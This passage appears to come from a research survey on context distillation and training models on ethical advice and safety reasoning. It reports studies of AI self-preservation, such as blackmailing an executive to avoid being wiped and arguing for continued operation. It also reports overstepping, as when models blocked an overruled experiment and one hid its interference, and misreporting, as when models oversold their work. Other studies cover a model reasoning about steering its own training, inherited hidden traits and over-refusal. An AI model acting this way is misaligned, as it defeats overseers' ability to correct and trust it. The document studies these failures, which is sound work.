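An example shows why the direction matters. Suppose the prompted teacher advises the sister to answer yes on the form 49.5 percent of the time and to decline to be a referee another 49.5 percent of the time. In the remaining 1 percent, it combines the two incoherently, telling her to decline and also to fill in the form. A student that reproduced these shares exactly would make the divergence zero in both directions, but a small or briefly trained student may only get close. The table compares two imperfect students.

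| | Answer yes | Decline | Muddled | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 0 | 0 |
| Spread-out student | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.31 | 0.78 |
| Concentrated student | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

Forward KL is lower for the spread-out student, because the concentrated student almost never gives an answer that the teacher gives half the time. Reverse KL is lower for the concentrated student, because 30 percent of the spread-out student's answers are ones the teacher hardly ever gives.

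With reverse KL, a teacher whose answers are split between two options can therefore produce a student that sounds certain. Nearly every user would get the same advice, and the student's initial leaning could determine which option it recommends. Forward KL preserves more of the split but makes the answers more muddled. A developer could avoid this tradeoff by having the teacher explain in each answer that both options are defensible. Even a student that concentrated on one answer would then convey the uncertainty.

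### What the student gained

Ye and colleagues tested two kinds of prompt. One was a system prompt that another method had optimized for answering medical questions or for classifying harmful posts. The other was a list of lessons that a model had written after attempting earlier math problems or games, without seeing an answer key. The table gives accuracy or, for games, the share won.

| Model and task | Untrained, no prompt | Untrained, with prompt | Forward KL, teacher's answers | Reverse KL, student's answers |
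|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 59.4% | 66.4% | 71.0% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 46.4% | 52.6% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful posts | 70.7% | 75.3% | 77.2% | 79.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmful posts | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, math | 75.0% | 79.0% | 79.5% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 9.4% | 48.4% | 51.6% | 53.9% |

The new method usually did better than the old one, but it changes both which model writes the answers and the direction of the KL, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The students also outperformed the prompted model they were trained to imitate, which Ye and colleagues attribute to the additional questions used in training. For math and games, they also reported results from whichever saved version of the student scored best on the test, which favors the trained models. A gain of two or three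 points on 128 games could easily be due to chance.

Two other results matter for repeated rounds of training. The Sokoban score was 53.9 percent when the teacher stayed fixed but 18.8 percent when the teacher's weights changed along with the student's. The student also forgot less when it wrote its own answers. After learning the prompt about harmful posts, it scored about 4 points higher on medical questions than a student trained the old way.

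### Putting the prompt back

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Returns*, found that a student that has absorbed a prompt often does worse when given the prompt again, although it shouldn't. The researchers trained students in 14 combinations of model and task, then tested each with and without the original prompt. In eight combinations, restoring the prompt lowered accuracy and made many correct answers wrong.

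The likely cause is that the objective covers only the student's answers without the prompt. Nothing in training controls what the changed weights do when the prompt is present. The remedy, no-context anchoring, adds a second term to the loss:

β · KL(M1(· | x), held fixed ‖ M1(· | c, x))

This term pulls the student's prompted answer toward its unprompted one. "Held fixed" means the term can't change the unprompted answer. The term's weight, β, is usually 0.5. The last column below gives the share of right answers that became wrong when the prompt was added back.

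| Model and task | Training | Without prompt | With prompt | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | Standard | 74.8% | 65.3% | 15.7% |
| | Anchored | 74.7% | 75.3% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, harmful posts | Standard | 75.3% | 74.2% | 7.5% |
| | Anchored | 76.4% | 76.6% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, FrozenLake (a navigation game) | Standard | 73.4% | 86.5% | 5.6% |
| | Anchored | 74.5% | 70.1% | 13.3% |

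Anchoring reduced the overturned share in 12 of the 14 combinations, and by an average of 7.2 points across all 14. It backfired on FrozenLake because anchoring taught the student to disregard a prompt it could still learn from.

The question-answering results are the most convincing because the models always chose their most probable token, so random sampling can't explain the changes. The games did involve random sampling. In another FrozenLake test, the prompt appeared to turn 41.2 percent of wins into losses, but the student lost 47.4 percent of all games with the prompt, so two unrelated sets of results would have produced a similar figure. Wang and colleagues also trained each student only once.

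For moral advice, anchoring trains the student to be consistent. If the student has wrongly learned to tell the sister to write "no", anchoring trains it to repeat that advice even when the prompt includes a reminder that the landlord will rely on the form. A developer should therefore check the unprompted verdicts before anchoring to them.

### Traits the developer didn't mean to teach

The student may also pick up traits unrelated to the intended lesson. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, had it continue lists of numbers, and removed any output that contained anything else. A student that started from the same base model and trained only on those numbers often came to favor the same animal. This is context distillation in which c is a statement such as "you love cats" and every question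 x is a list of numbers.

The effect also occurs in ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), biased teachers paraphrased text faithfully. Training on the paraphrases raised students' preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points when the text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. So removing training examples that mention a bias may not remove the bias.

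Later work has found the effect to be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Training raised the share of a Qwen student's answers that named wolves from 8.9 percent to as much as 50.4 percent. That share fell to 12.9 percent when the researchers removed the system prompt used in training. The effect was weak when the trained addition was very small or very large, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so LoRA may not explain those results.

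Transfer also depends on the kind of trait and the choice of models. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from prompted teachers in only one of four models, and none for a more complex belief, that AI is superior to humans. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a Qwen student trained on an OLMo teacher's numbers didn't acquire the teacher's preferences. Context distillation usually starts the teacher and student from the same model, which is riskier. Still, none of these studies showed a considered moral view, such as putting family before honesty, passing through unrelated text. In moral training data, such a bias is more likely to spread through the verdicts.

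A developer who tests for one inherited trait could also miss a related one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's favorite color could emerge in the student as a preference for a similar color. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) found that traits faded slowly over successive students when each was trained from a fresh copy of the base model. No one has tested whether traits would grow if each round continued from the last student, as it might in repeated amplification and distillation. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that identified and blocked this kind of trait transfer in its tests without harming task performance.

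### When the generator considers its own training

Distillation assumes that the teacher's answers show how it behaves with the prompt. This assumption is less safe if the teacher takes into account that its answers may train another model. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, describes reasoning of this kind in transcripts of ordinary evaluations that hadn't mentioned training or future models. GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that a bad action now could be reinforced and become more likely later, and it took this into account when deciding what to do.

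GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training and keep those goals. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about how to earn reward during reinforcement learning. OpenAI has described similar reasoning in an internal model, which sometimes avoided behavior that training might reinforce and sometimes went ahead anyway.

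These are selected examples, and they don't show that any model has distorted a set of moral training data. But a generator might advise the sister to be honest because that is good for her, or give the same advice to make later models value honesty. The chain of thought may reveal which, so a developer who plans to delete the reasoning before training should first search it for attempts to influence later models.

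## Anthropic's training on constitution-guided ethical advice

Context distillation trains a student model to answer much as its prompted teacher did, usually on the same kind of question. *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) tested for a broader effect. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4 write advice for people facing ethical dilemmas and revise it with the constitution in view, then trained Sonnet 4 on the revised answers and checked whether it behaved better when it faced temptations itself. Because the same model wrote the data and learned from it, this is an unusually direct test of whether a model can improve by training on its own amplified answers.

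### Temptations in a fictional workplace

In the test, a model works as an agent at a fictional company. Its system prompt gives it a goal, and it has access to tools such as email. It then finds an unethical way to protect itself or advance its goal. In one scenario, the goal is to serve American interests. The model reads that an executive named Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him into stopping. In other scenarios, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Anthropic calls such misconduct agentic misalignment. The misalignment rates below are averages over blackmail, sabotage and framing.

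According to Anthropic's shorter account of the work, Claude Opus 4 used blackmail up to 96 percent of the time. Ignorance doesn't seem to have been the cause. In one transcript, a model recognized that using the affair might count as blackmail, called the situation "an ethical gray area", and went ahead because a shutdown would stop it from serving its goal.

Anthropic attributes the misbehavior mostly to a gap in training. The vast majority of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary conversations without agentic tool use. The researchers think that in an unfamiliar setting, the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acts as AIs in fiction often do. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

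### Good behavior with and without reasons

Anthropic's researchers tried training on good behavior in similar scenarios. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. Fine-tuning Sonnet 4 on these transcripts reduced its misalignment rate only from 22 to 15 percent. Selecting transcripts with Anthropic's preference model was even less effective.

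*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) also reports little benefit from filtering. In its experiments, fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on synthetic agent transcripts raised the model's information-leak rate from 4.6 to about 24 percent, and removing the harmful actions from the transcripts beforehand made no meaningful difference.

Anthropic's researchers next added a prompt about values while the model wrote the transcripts, then deleted the prompt before training. In the best version, they told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, oppose deception, argue openly against unjust rules and leave final decisions to humans. They again kept only transcripts in which the assistant resisted. Training on these transcripts cut the misalignment rate to about 3 percent, and enlarging the training set from about 29 million to 85 million tokens cut it to about 1 percent.

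The assistant behaves well in both sets of transcripts, but it explains its reasons more fully in those written with the prompt. In one transcript written without the prompt, a model that assesses damaged ships dwelt on a rival system's dangerous flaws, then refused in one sentence to sabotage it. In one written with the prompt, a model that could have falsified performance records listed its obligations, criticized the measure its employer was using, and planned to object through proper channels. The transcripts with fuller explanations were much better training data. Results were similar when every set had the same number of transcripts, so quantity doesn't explain the difference. The prompt may also have changed the tone or length of the answers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the reasons.

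Training on near copies of a test can also hide a problem without fixing it. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios of this kind before releasing it. The model almost never blackmailed anyone, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on those scenarios.

### Six steps to a piece of advice

The researchers therefore looked for training data that was less like the test. In what they call the "difficult advice" set, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only gives advice. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight, so the sister's question about the landlord's form would fit well. Producing the set took six steps:

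1. The pipeline divides the constitution into sections that different prompts can address.
2. Claude invents situations in which a user wants help with a difficult problem of moderately high stakes.
3. Claude drafts the prompt, including the user's message.
4. Claude reviews the prompt, with guidance from the researchers, and rewrites it.
5. Claude answers, with a system prompt that encourages it to follow the constitution.
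6. A new instance of Claude reads the whole exchange alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrites the answer to match it as closely as possible.

In the sister's case, step 4 might remove an opening where she gives her name, since real users rarely do that. The draft from step 5 might contain only the advice not to write "no". In step 6, Claude might add that the landlord will rely on her answer and that her brother could explain the arrears himself.

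Training on three million tokens of this advice brought the misalignment rate to about 1 percent, matching the result of training on 85 million tokens of workplace scenarios. The model trained on advice also had the best overall score for misaligned behavior on an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which covers a wider range of conduct.

However, the researchers began by giving Claude a summary of the behavior that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. They then asked it for relevant principles from the constitution. The advice set therefore targeted the fault that the test measures, even though its scenarios looked nothing like the test's.

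### What the revision contributed

When the researchers skipped step 4, the misalignment rate was 2 percent, within the margin of error of the full procedure, but it was 19 percent when they skipped step 6. Training on Sonnet 4's first drafts was therefore barely better than no training, even though Sonnet 4 wrote them with a relevant part of the constitution in its system prompt. Rewriting the finished answers accounted for about 18 of the 21 points of improvement. Constitutional AI also relied on rewriting, but it used a model that, unlike Sonnet 4, had not already been through safety training.

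Anthropic did not use a stronger model to supply the answers. It chose Sonnet 4 because the more capable Opus 4 was more prone to agentic misalignment. (An appendix mentions only "the frontier model at the time", but the main text attributes these results to Sonnet 4.) The experiment is good evidence that a model's revised answers can make better training data than its first drafts. The trained model also avoided misconduct more often than the model that generated its training data, about 99 percent of the time compared with 78 percent before training.

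These figures give the student's total improvement, q(M1) − q(M0), but not how it divides between amplification and copying. To find that out, the researchers would have to run the test on Sonnet 4 while letting it revise each plan against the constitution before acting. For comparison, they could also have Claude rewrite its advice without seeing the constitution. If those rewrites worked as well, most of the benefit would come from making a second attempt; otherwise, more of it would come from the constitution, whose content people chose.

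The test also measures how a model behaves under temptation, not how well it judges hard moral questions. Few people doubt that an agent shouldn't blackmail an executive to avoid being wiped. Sonnet 4 could improve from 78 to 99 percent just by acting more reliably on moral judgments it could already make.

Anthropic published one full piece of advice, chosen at random, and it is quite different from a hard verdict. A cybersecurity architect for a power grid asks whether to raise the share of network capacity that automated defenses can affect without human approval from 10 percent to 20 or 25. Claude declines to recommend a number because it lacks knowledge of the grid and thinks operations staff and executives should be involved. It asks what caused an earlier outage and proposes faster approvals and different limits for different levels of risk.

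This is sensible advice, but the workplace test can't show whether it is better than what Sonnet 4 would have given before training. The answer respects human oversight, which may help explain why such examples discourage blackmail. The sister needs a different kind of help from a model, because no one else has the authority to decide what she writes. To measure improvement on questions like hers, researchers could ask people to compare Sonnet 4's advice from before and after training, without telling them which is which.

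Anthropic switched off extended thinking, Claude's separate chain of thought, in all of this data, so the "reasoning" in these experiments is the explanation that a user can read. The results don't show whether training on private reasoning, as in deliberative alignment, would work better or worse. The explanations seemed to carry over to the test. One model trained on the advice considered five responses to Kyle's plan, rejected blackmail as a betrayal of basic ethical principles, and decided to accept the wipe because the company's leaders had approved it.

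### Documents, stories and later training

Anthropic also trained models on text resembling ordinary web pages, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution, and on fictional stories in which AIs behave well. A large dataset that emphasized stories cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, though the stories weren't about blackmail. The researchers hoped to change what the model expects an AI to do. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes the opposite concern, "self-fulfilling misalignment", in which models that read about misbehaving AIs learn to misbehave.

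Models learned the facts of the constitution better from documents than from conversations containing the same information. Models that remembered more of the constitution also blackmailed less, so they seem to have learned more than its wording. But they still gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and this difference remained in Opus 4.5.

Anthropic tested whether the improvements would last by taking a smaller model at four stages of preparation and training each version further with reinforcement learning. The versions that started out better stayed ahead. However, this later training targeted harmlessness, so it probably reinforced the improvements. Training a model to write code or complete long tasks could weaken them more, and Anthropic doesn't claim that its method would stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating.

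### Attempts to reproduce the effect

In *Constitutional adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) adapted the pipeline to open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They produced one set of advice and stories from Claude's constitution and, by nearly the same process, another from a handbook about careful work that had no moral content. They trained a small add-on on each set and also tested the difference between the two add-ons. In scenarios where a model could leak embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid a shutdown, the add-on trained on the constitution-based set almost eliminated leaking.

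The handbook's add-on made models easier to jailbreak, which suggests that the values in the text matter, not just the careful writing. Subtracting the handbook's effect gave the best protection against long, multi-turn attacks, but models refused harmless requests 10 to 18 percentage points more often and did somewhat worse at coding and using tools. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the data, so the study doesn't test whether a model can learn from its own revisions.

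A simpler experiment raises doubts about why explanations help. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a small Qwen model to put its final answers to math questions in a box. After training, it boxed about 10 percent of its answers to other kinds of questions. When every training answer included a sentence stating the rule, the figure rose to 94.5 percent. But a sentence that said only that the question was one of a larger set raised it to 62.5 percent, and the researchers couldn't explain why. Other irrelevant sentences had smaller effects.

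They also found that giving reasons can strengthen a bad trait. A Qwen model argued more strongly for keeping itself running when its training answers explained why its continued operation mattered than when that rationale was toned down. If step 6 works the same way, it would spread a mistaken principle as effectively as a sound one.

The closest comparison to Anthropic's self-training used Qwen3-32B and a written philosophy of impermanence meant to make a model less attached to its own survival. Misconduct here means the average rate at which the model chose murder or stole its own weights in fictional scenarios.

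| Who wrote the training answers | Misconduct | Accuracy on hard science questions |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 40–46% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B itself | 12% | 61% |
| Claude Opus | 2–3% | 48% |

Training Qwen on its own answers removed most of the misconduct. Training it on Claude's answers removed more, but did more damage to its other abilities. The researchers didn't measure all the versions together, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Mixing Claude's answers with Qwen's responses to unrelated questions worked best, with 4 percent misconduct and 69 percent accuracy.

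Further training could quickly undo this improvement. In a single run, de la Fuente and Conmy continued training a model on harmless examples unrelated to the philosophy, and at the worst point it had lost 88 percent of its improvement. A model first trained on documents about the philosophy lost 39 percent, which supports Anthropic's view that documents and example answers work best together.

Training on a constitution can also have unwelcome effects. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), the rate at which OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to a set of requests fell from 8.1 percent to at most 1.4 percent after such training. But its rate of subtly misaligned answers rose from 1 percent to between 15 and 40.5 percent after reinforcement learning, depending on the kind of rules. That test showed no egregious misalignment, and the grader flagged some answers for political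 sensitivity, so the increase may overstate the harm.

### Doubts about perfect scores

Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5 itself is a poor example because Anthropic trained it on scenarios much like the test. In that model's system card, Anthropic declined to publish full results for its expanded set of scenarios. Haiku 4.5 often remarked that it might be in a test, so the company did not trust the results to show how it would behave in a real situation.

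The problem persists. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* notes that Anthropic found more such remarks from Opus 4.8 than from other recent models. This doubt applies less to the Sonnet 4 experiments because Anthropic finished pretraining the model before publishing the scenarios, though a model can still treat an unfamiliar scenario as a likely test.

A perfect score also no longer distinguishes Anthropic's method from others. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated a blackmail scenario and a corporate espionage scenario with models from several developers, and every model refused to do harm. It concludes that researchers now need harder, less widely known scenarios.

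An agent that resists dramatic temptations such as blackmail could still have some common faults. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that oversell their work, fail to mention problems, and claim to have finished when they haven't.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for failures in new settings. In one, an agent at a fictional AI project has objected to an experiment that would remove a model's internal representations of introspection, and the project's leader overrules the agent. Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13 and Opus 4.8 in 5. The Claude models always told the team what they had done, while Gemini 3.1 Pro hid its interference in 11 of 20 runs.

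These numbers aren't a fair ranking of the models, because the researchers designed the scenario by searching for failures, especially in Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They show that a model can stop blackmailing people and still act on its own moral objections without permission. Training on ethical reasons might encourage such behavior, but GPT-5.5 also intervened openly in 7 of 20 runs, so it can occur without Anthropic's advice data.

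## Passing safety and moral reasoning from large models to small ones

Anthropic's Sonnet 4 learned from advice that it had revised itself. Developers of small models often train them on a larger model's reasoning instead, because a small model may do badly when it works through a policy on its own, as LLaMA-3 8B did under detailed safety rules. This is deliberative alignment with a separate teacher, so the student can learn from the teacher's skill as well as from the policy text.

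### A thousand examples from DeepSeek-R1

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, built a training set of this kind in five steps:

1. They collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961.
2. GPT-4o sorted the requests into eight categories, such as privacy, self-harm and illicit behavior. Each category has its own policy, with an objective and rules for responding.
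3. DeepSeek-R1, a large open reasoning model, answered each request with the relevant policy in its prompt.
4. GPT-4o scored each result on whether it was safe, whether it applied only the relevant rules, and whether the reasoning was logical and matched the answer. Only 2,368 results, about 6 percent, scored 10 on all three.
5. The researchers cut these to 1,000 by repeatedly removing the most overrepresented example.

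In the last step, they scored each remaining example by multiplying its source's share of the remaining data by its category's share. An example from a source with 20 percent of the data and a category with 30 percent would score 0.06. They removed the highest-scoring examples first, but did not remove any example whose source or category had a below-average share.

The students were five models that DeepSeek had already trained on R1's outputs. The table shows the percentage of responses that Llama-Guard, a safety classifier, labeled safe on four sets of harmful requests, and the average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge. The "ordinary version" is a model of the same family and size that had conventional safety training instead of training on R1's reasoning.

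| Student | Safe before | Safe after | Safe, ordinary version | Reasoning before | Reasoning after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35.8 | 90.3 | 81.6 | 44.2 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45.4 | 93.3 | 80.7 | 60.4 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.7 | 94.6 | 85.0 | 56.3 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 64.5 | 95.6 | 86.5 | 70.2 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.4 | 96.1 | 88.0 | 74.8 | 76.1 |

Safety rose by 40 percentage points on average, and reasoning fell by 1.1. Most of the safety gain brought the students level with the ordinary versions, and the rest put them 8 to 13 points ahead. The reasoning scores are noisy because one of the five tests has only 30 questions. Two of those questions account for 1.3 points of the 7B model's 3-point loss.

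Over-refusal was a larger problem. Every request in the training set was harmful, and two of the trained students answered only 68.9 percent of the harmless but alarming requests in XSTest. Adding harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones raised this to 78.1 percent, while safety fell from 94.0 to 90.3 percent.

Wang and colleagues tested the filter by training the two smallest students on 1,000 examples with lower scores, which made them about 12 points less safe. Training them on 1,000 examples from SafeChain, an earlier collection whose reasoning doesn't cite policies, made them 25 points less safe. But SafeChain also includes harmless requests, which discourage refusal, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of citing a policy.

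Deleting the reasoning from the training examples reduced the 1.5B student's safety from 90.3 to 54.1 percent and the 8B student's from 94.6 to 89.5 percent. But it made models that don't normally reason before answering safer. The ordinary Llama was safe 97.7 percent of the time after training on answers alone, compared with 91.4 percent after training on answers with reasoning. Students seem to learn best from examples in the format they already use.

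### Safer teachers and their students

Pathmanathan and Huang used the 41,000 STAR-1 requests to compare seven teachers, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and six ordinary students, with 0.5 to 14 billion. Larger teachers gave fewer harmful answers to the training requests, but their students were not reliably safer, even when some teachers and students shared a base model. Differences between students persisted after reinforcement learning.

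The damage from weak teachers was easier to predict. When the 14B student learned from the 1.5B teacher, its scores on school mathematics and general knowledge fell by 48 to 57 percent. The filter checked only whether answers were safe, so it would have accepted a safe refusal with poor reasoning.

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, also found that a strong reasoner can be a poor teacher. Their teacher models wrote step-by-step reasoning under guidelines, and the researchers deleted the guidelines before training Llama-3.1-8B. The short guidelines covered only how to reason, while the fuller ones added matters such as the user's intent and cultural sensitivity. The table shows the student's attack success rate when requests were rewritten in the past tense or supported by persuasive arguments.

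| Teacher | Past tense, short guidelines | Past tense, fuller | Persuasion, short guidelines | Persuasion, fuller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17% | 12% | 44% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 43% | 32% | 64% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B | 64% | 34% | 80% | 42% |

The only teacher built for long reasoning produced the least safe student under the short guidelines. With the fuller guidelines, it produced a better student than Qwen2.5-72B did with the short ones. A developer might therefore gain as much from improving the guidelines as from finding a better teacher. The cheapest way to choose a teacher is probably to train a small student on a sample of each candidate's outputs and test the students.

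### Safety knowledge the student doesn't reliably use

A small model may not need to learn about safety from a larger one if it already has the knowledge. Wang, Qin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests without reasoning first, then sampled several answers to each attack and counted the attack as failed if any answer was safe. With eight samples, the success rate fell from 92 to 64 percent for attacks that used persuasion and from 50 to 32 percent for attacks that put the request in the past tense. They concluded that the model has safety knowledge that refusal training doesn't consistently bring out.

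This is a generous measure. If every answer had only a 10 percent chance of being safe, eight samples would include a safe one 57 percent of the time, and 64 samples almost always would. Pathmanathan and Huang have stronger evidence from sampling eight answers per request from their trained students. Many requests that had drawn an unsafe answer on a single attempt drew safe ones more than half the time. A majority vote would probably have corrected those failures.

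They also compared how the student represents an answer before and after training. A model's internal state at the last word of an answer is a list of numbers, h, and the similarity between the two versions is

sim = (h_trained · h_original) / (|h_trained| |h_original|)

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Unsafe answers were more similar to the original model's representation than safe ones. Choosing the least similar of eight answers reduced attack success by 28 to 35 percent on average across three sets of attacks, but scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by 8 and 11 percent. Choosing the answer the model was most certain about increased attack success by 46 to 87 percent, so its confidence was a bad guide to safety.

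Pathmanathan and Huang attribute the unsafe answers to behavior left over from the original model. That is plausible, but the original model tended to comply with such requests, so any compliant answer would resemble its behavior, whatever the cause.

### Letting the student write its own safety reasoning

*THINKSAFE* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses context distillation without a separate teacher model. A frozen copy of the student answers harmless requests normally, but for each harmful request it is given an added instruction: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt." Llama-Guard filters out unsafe responses, and the student trains on the rest without the instruction.

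The argument for self-generated data is that it changes the student less. Let p be the student's original distribution of answers to a request, α the probability that such an answer passes the filter, and p⁺ the distribution of its own passing answers. For any target r made up only of passing answers,

KL(r ‖ p) = −ln α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

The first term is the same for every target, and equals 1.6 if the student passes 20 percent of the time. The second term is zero only when the target is the student's own passing answers, so a teacher that answers differently adds to the total. The added instruction can also change the mix of passing answers, and Lee and colleagues derive a condition under which the total is still lower than the teacher's. They note that a smaller divergence doesn't guarantee a better student.

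On Qwen3-8B, training on answers written with the instruction lowered the average of three harmful-response rates and the over-refusal rate from 19.6 to 4.5 percent. Training on filtered answers written without the instruction raised it slightly, to 21.3 percent. But that version kept a request only if all five sampled answers were safe. A request the model handles safely half the time had only a 3 percent chance (0.5⁵) of being kept, so the training set contained mostly requests that needed no improvement. The comparison would have been fairer if the filter had kept any single safe answer.

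The researchers supply the verdict and the student only adds reasons for it, as in CADA, the method that rewarded refusals that came with reasons. A developer could similarly tell a model that the sister shouldn't write "no" and have it explain why, but the developer would first have to decide that this is the right advice.

### The safety tax

Safety training can reduce a model's reasoning ability, a loss called the safety tax. Training for reasoning can also weaken safety, as suggested by the gap between the students before STAR-1 training and their ordinary versions.

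Lee and colleagues compared several repairs on two 8B models. "Unsafe or over-refusing" is the average described above, and "reasoning" is average accuracy on four tests.

| Training | R1-distilled Llama: unsafe or over-refusing | Reasoning | Qwen3: unsafe or over-refusing | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 67.7% | 19.6% | 76.1% |
| Refusals with a fixed line of reasoning | 28.9% | 62.9% | 23.0% | 78.0% |
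| SafeChain | 33.7% | 64.1% | 29.4% | 78.7% |
| STAR-1 | 13.6% | 64.5% | 15.4% | 78.6% |
| ThinkSafe | 19.1% | 67.6% | 4.5% | 78.4% |

For the R1-distilled Llama, ThinkSafe almost eliminated the tax, though STAR-1 made the model safer. Qwen3-8B paid no tax under any of these methods.

One explanation is that training on a teacher's text forces the student away from its usual way of reasoning. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model, and a value of 7 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. STAR-1's examples had a perplexity of 7.35 for Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 1.55 for the model's own examples. In another test, Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points of reasoning accuracy after training on data from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a model of similar size. Its accuracy fell well below the teacher's, so the student wasn't just matching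 a weaker teacher. A teacher from another model family may reduce the risk of subliminal learning, but this result suggests it can increase the loss in reasoning accuracy.

ThinkSafe's safety advantage over STAR-1 could be smaller than it looks, however. On StrongREJECT, the R1-distilled Qwen 7B gave safe answers about 36 percent of the time before training in both papers. After training on STAR-1, the rate was 99 percent in the original paper but only 52 percent in the ThinkSafe experiments. The original researchers updated all the model's weights, while Lee and colleagues used LoRA on part of the model, which may have been too little training for such a small dataset.

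### Distilling moral reasoning into a small model

Refusing harmful requests is a narrow kind of moral judgment. Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, tested a wider range of dilemmas. They first compared prompts on 12 open models with 3 to 123 billion parameters. Depending on the prompt, a model had to give only a verdict, give reasons first, apply a list of values and an ethical theory, or follow a procedure, such as considering everyone affected.

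The best procedure, "first principles", has the model list the facts, identify the values in conflict, and say which considerations mattered most and least. In the sister's case, the facts would include that the landlord relies on the form, and the values in conflict would be honesty and loyalty to her brother.

Asking for reasons raised accuracy by an average of 3.6 points over asking only for a verdict, while the values prompt raised it by 3.7 and the first-principles prompt by 7.3. The values prompt combined psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic values with care ethics, which emphasizes empathy and responsibility in relationships. The researchers chose that pair after trying 32 combinations, but the choice of ethical theory mattered little, since average accuracy ranged only from 59.1 to 62.7 percent. They chose the pair using the same datasets on which they then measured its benefit,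 so the measured gain is probably slightly too high.

Next, they had Llama-3.3-70B and the 123-billion-parameter Mistral Large write structured reasoning and verdicts, and trained Llama-3.2-3B on them. The loss combined the usual fine-tuning objective with a penalty when the student's reasoning diverged in meaning from the teacher's:

L = L_imitation + 0.5 · L_consistency

Neither term asks whether the teacher is right. The table gives accuracy with the first-principles prompt before distillation.

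| Dataset | Training examples | 3B student | Llama teacher | Mistral teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value Kaleidoscope | 40,000 | 55.6% | 78.9% | 78.0% |
| UniMoral | 882 | 62.9% | 74.3% | 74.7% |
| ETHICS (duties) | 18,164 | 53.7% | 75.4% | 76.4% |

Training improved the student's performance on all three datasets and closed much of the gap to its teachers. First-principles reasoning produced the largest gains. The student began near chance on two of these two-option tests, so it had a lot to learn about the tasks themselves.

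"Correct" also means something different in each dataset. In Value Kaleidoscope, the task is to judge whether a particular value supports or opposes an action. GPT-4 generated the labels and people checked them. In UniMoral, the correct answer is the choice an individual annotator made, and the dataset includes annotators' self-descriptions. In one case, a scientist can publish a cure or keep it private and work with a drug company. The correct answer is to keep it private, because that is what the annotator chose, a bakery manager who values family and looks after the staff. Predicting that choice is a reasonable test of understanding a person, but it is weak evidence of good moral judgment.

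A single accuracy score can also hide instability. *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models* (2025) found considerable randomness in models' answers to value questions, and the models' stated confidence didn't always reflect that randomness. A developer should sample the student's answers repeatedly before concluding that its judgment is stable.

### Learning to reason or learning the form

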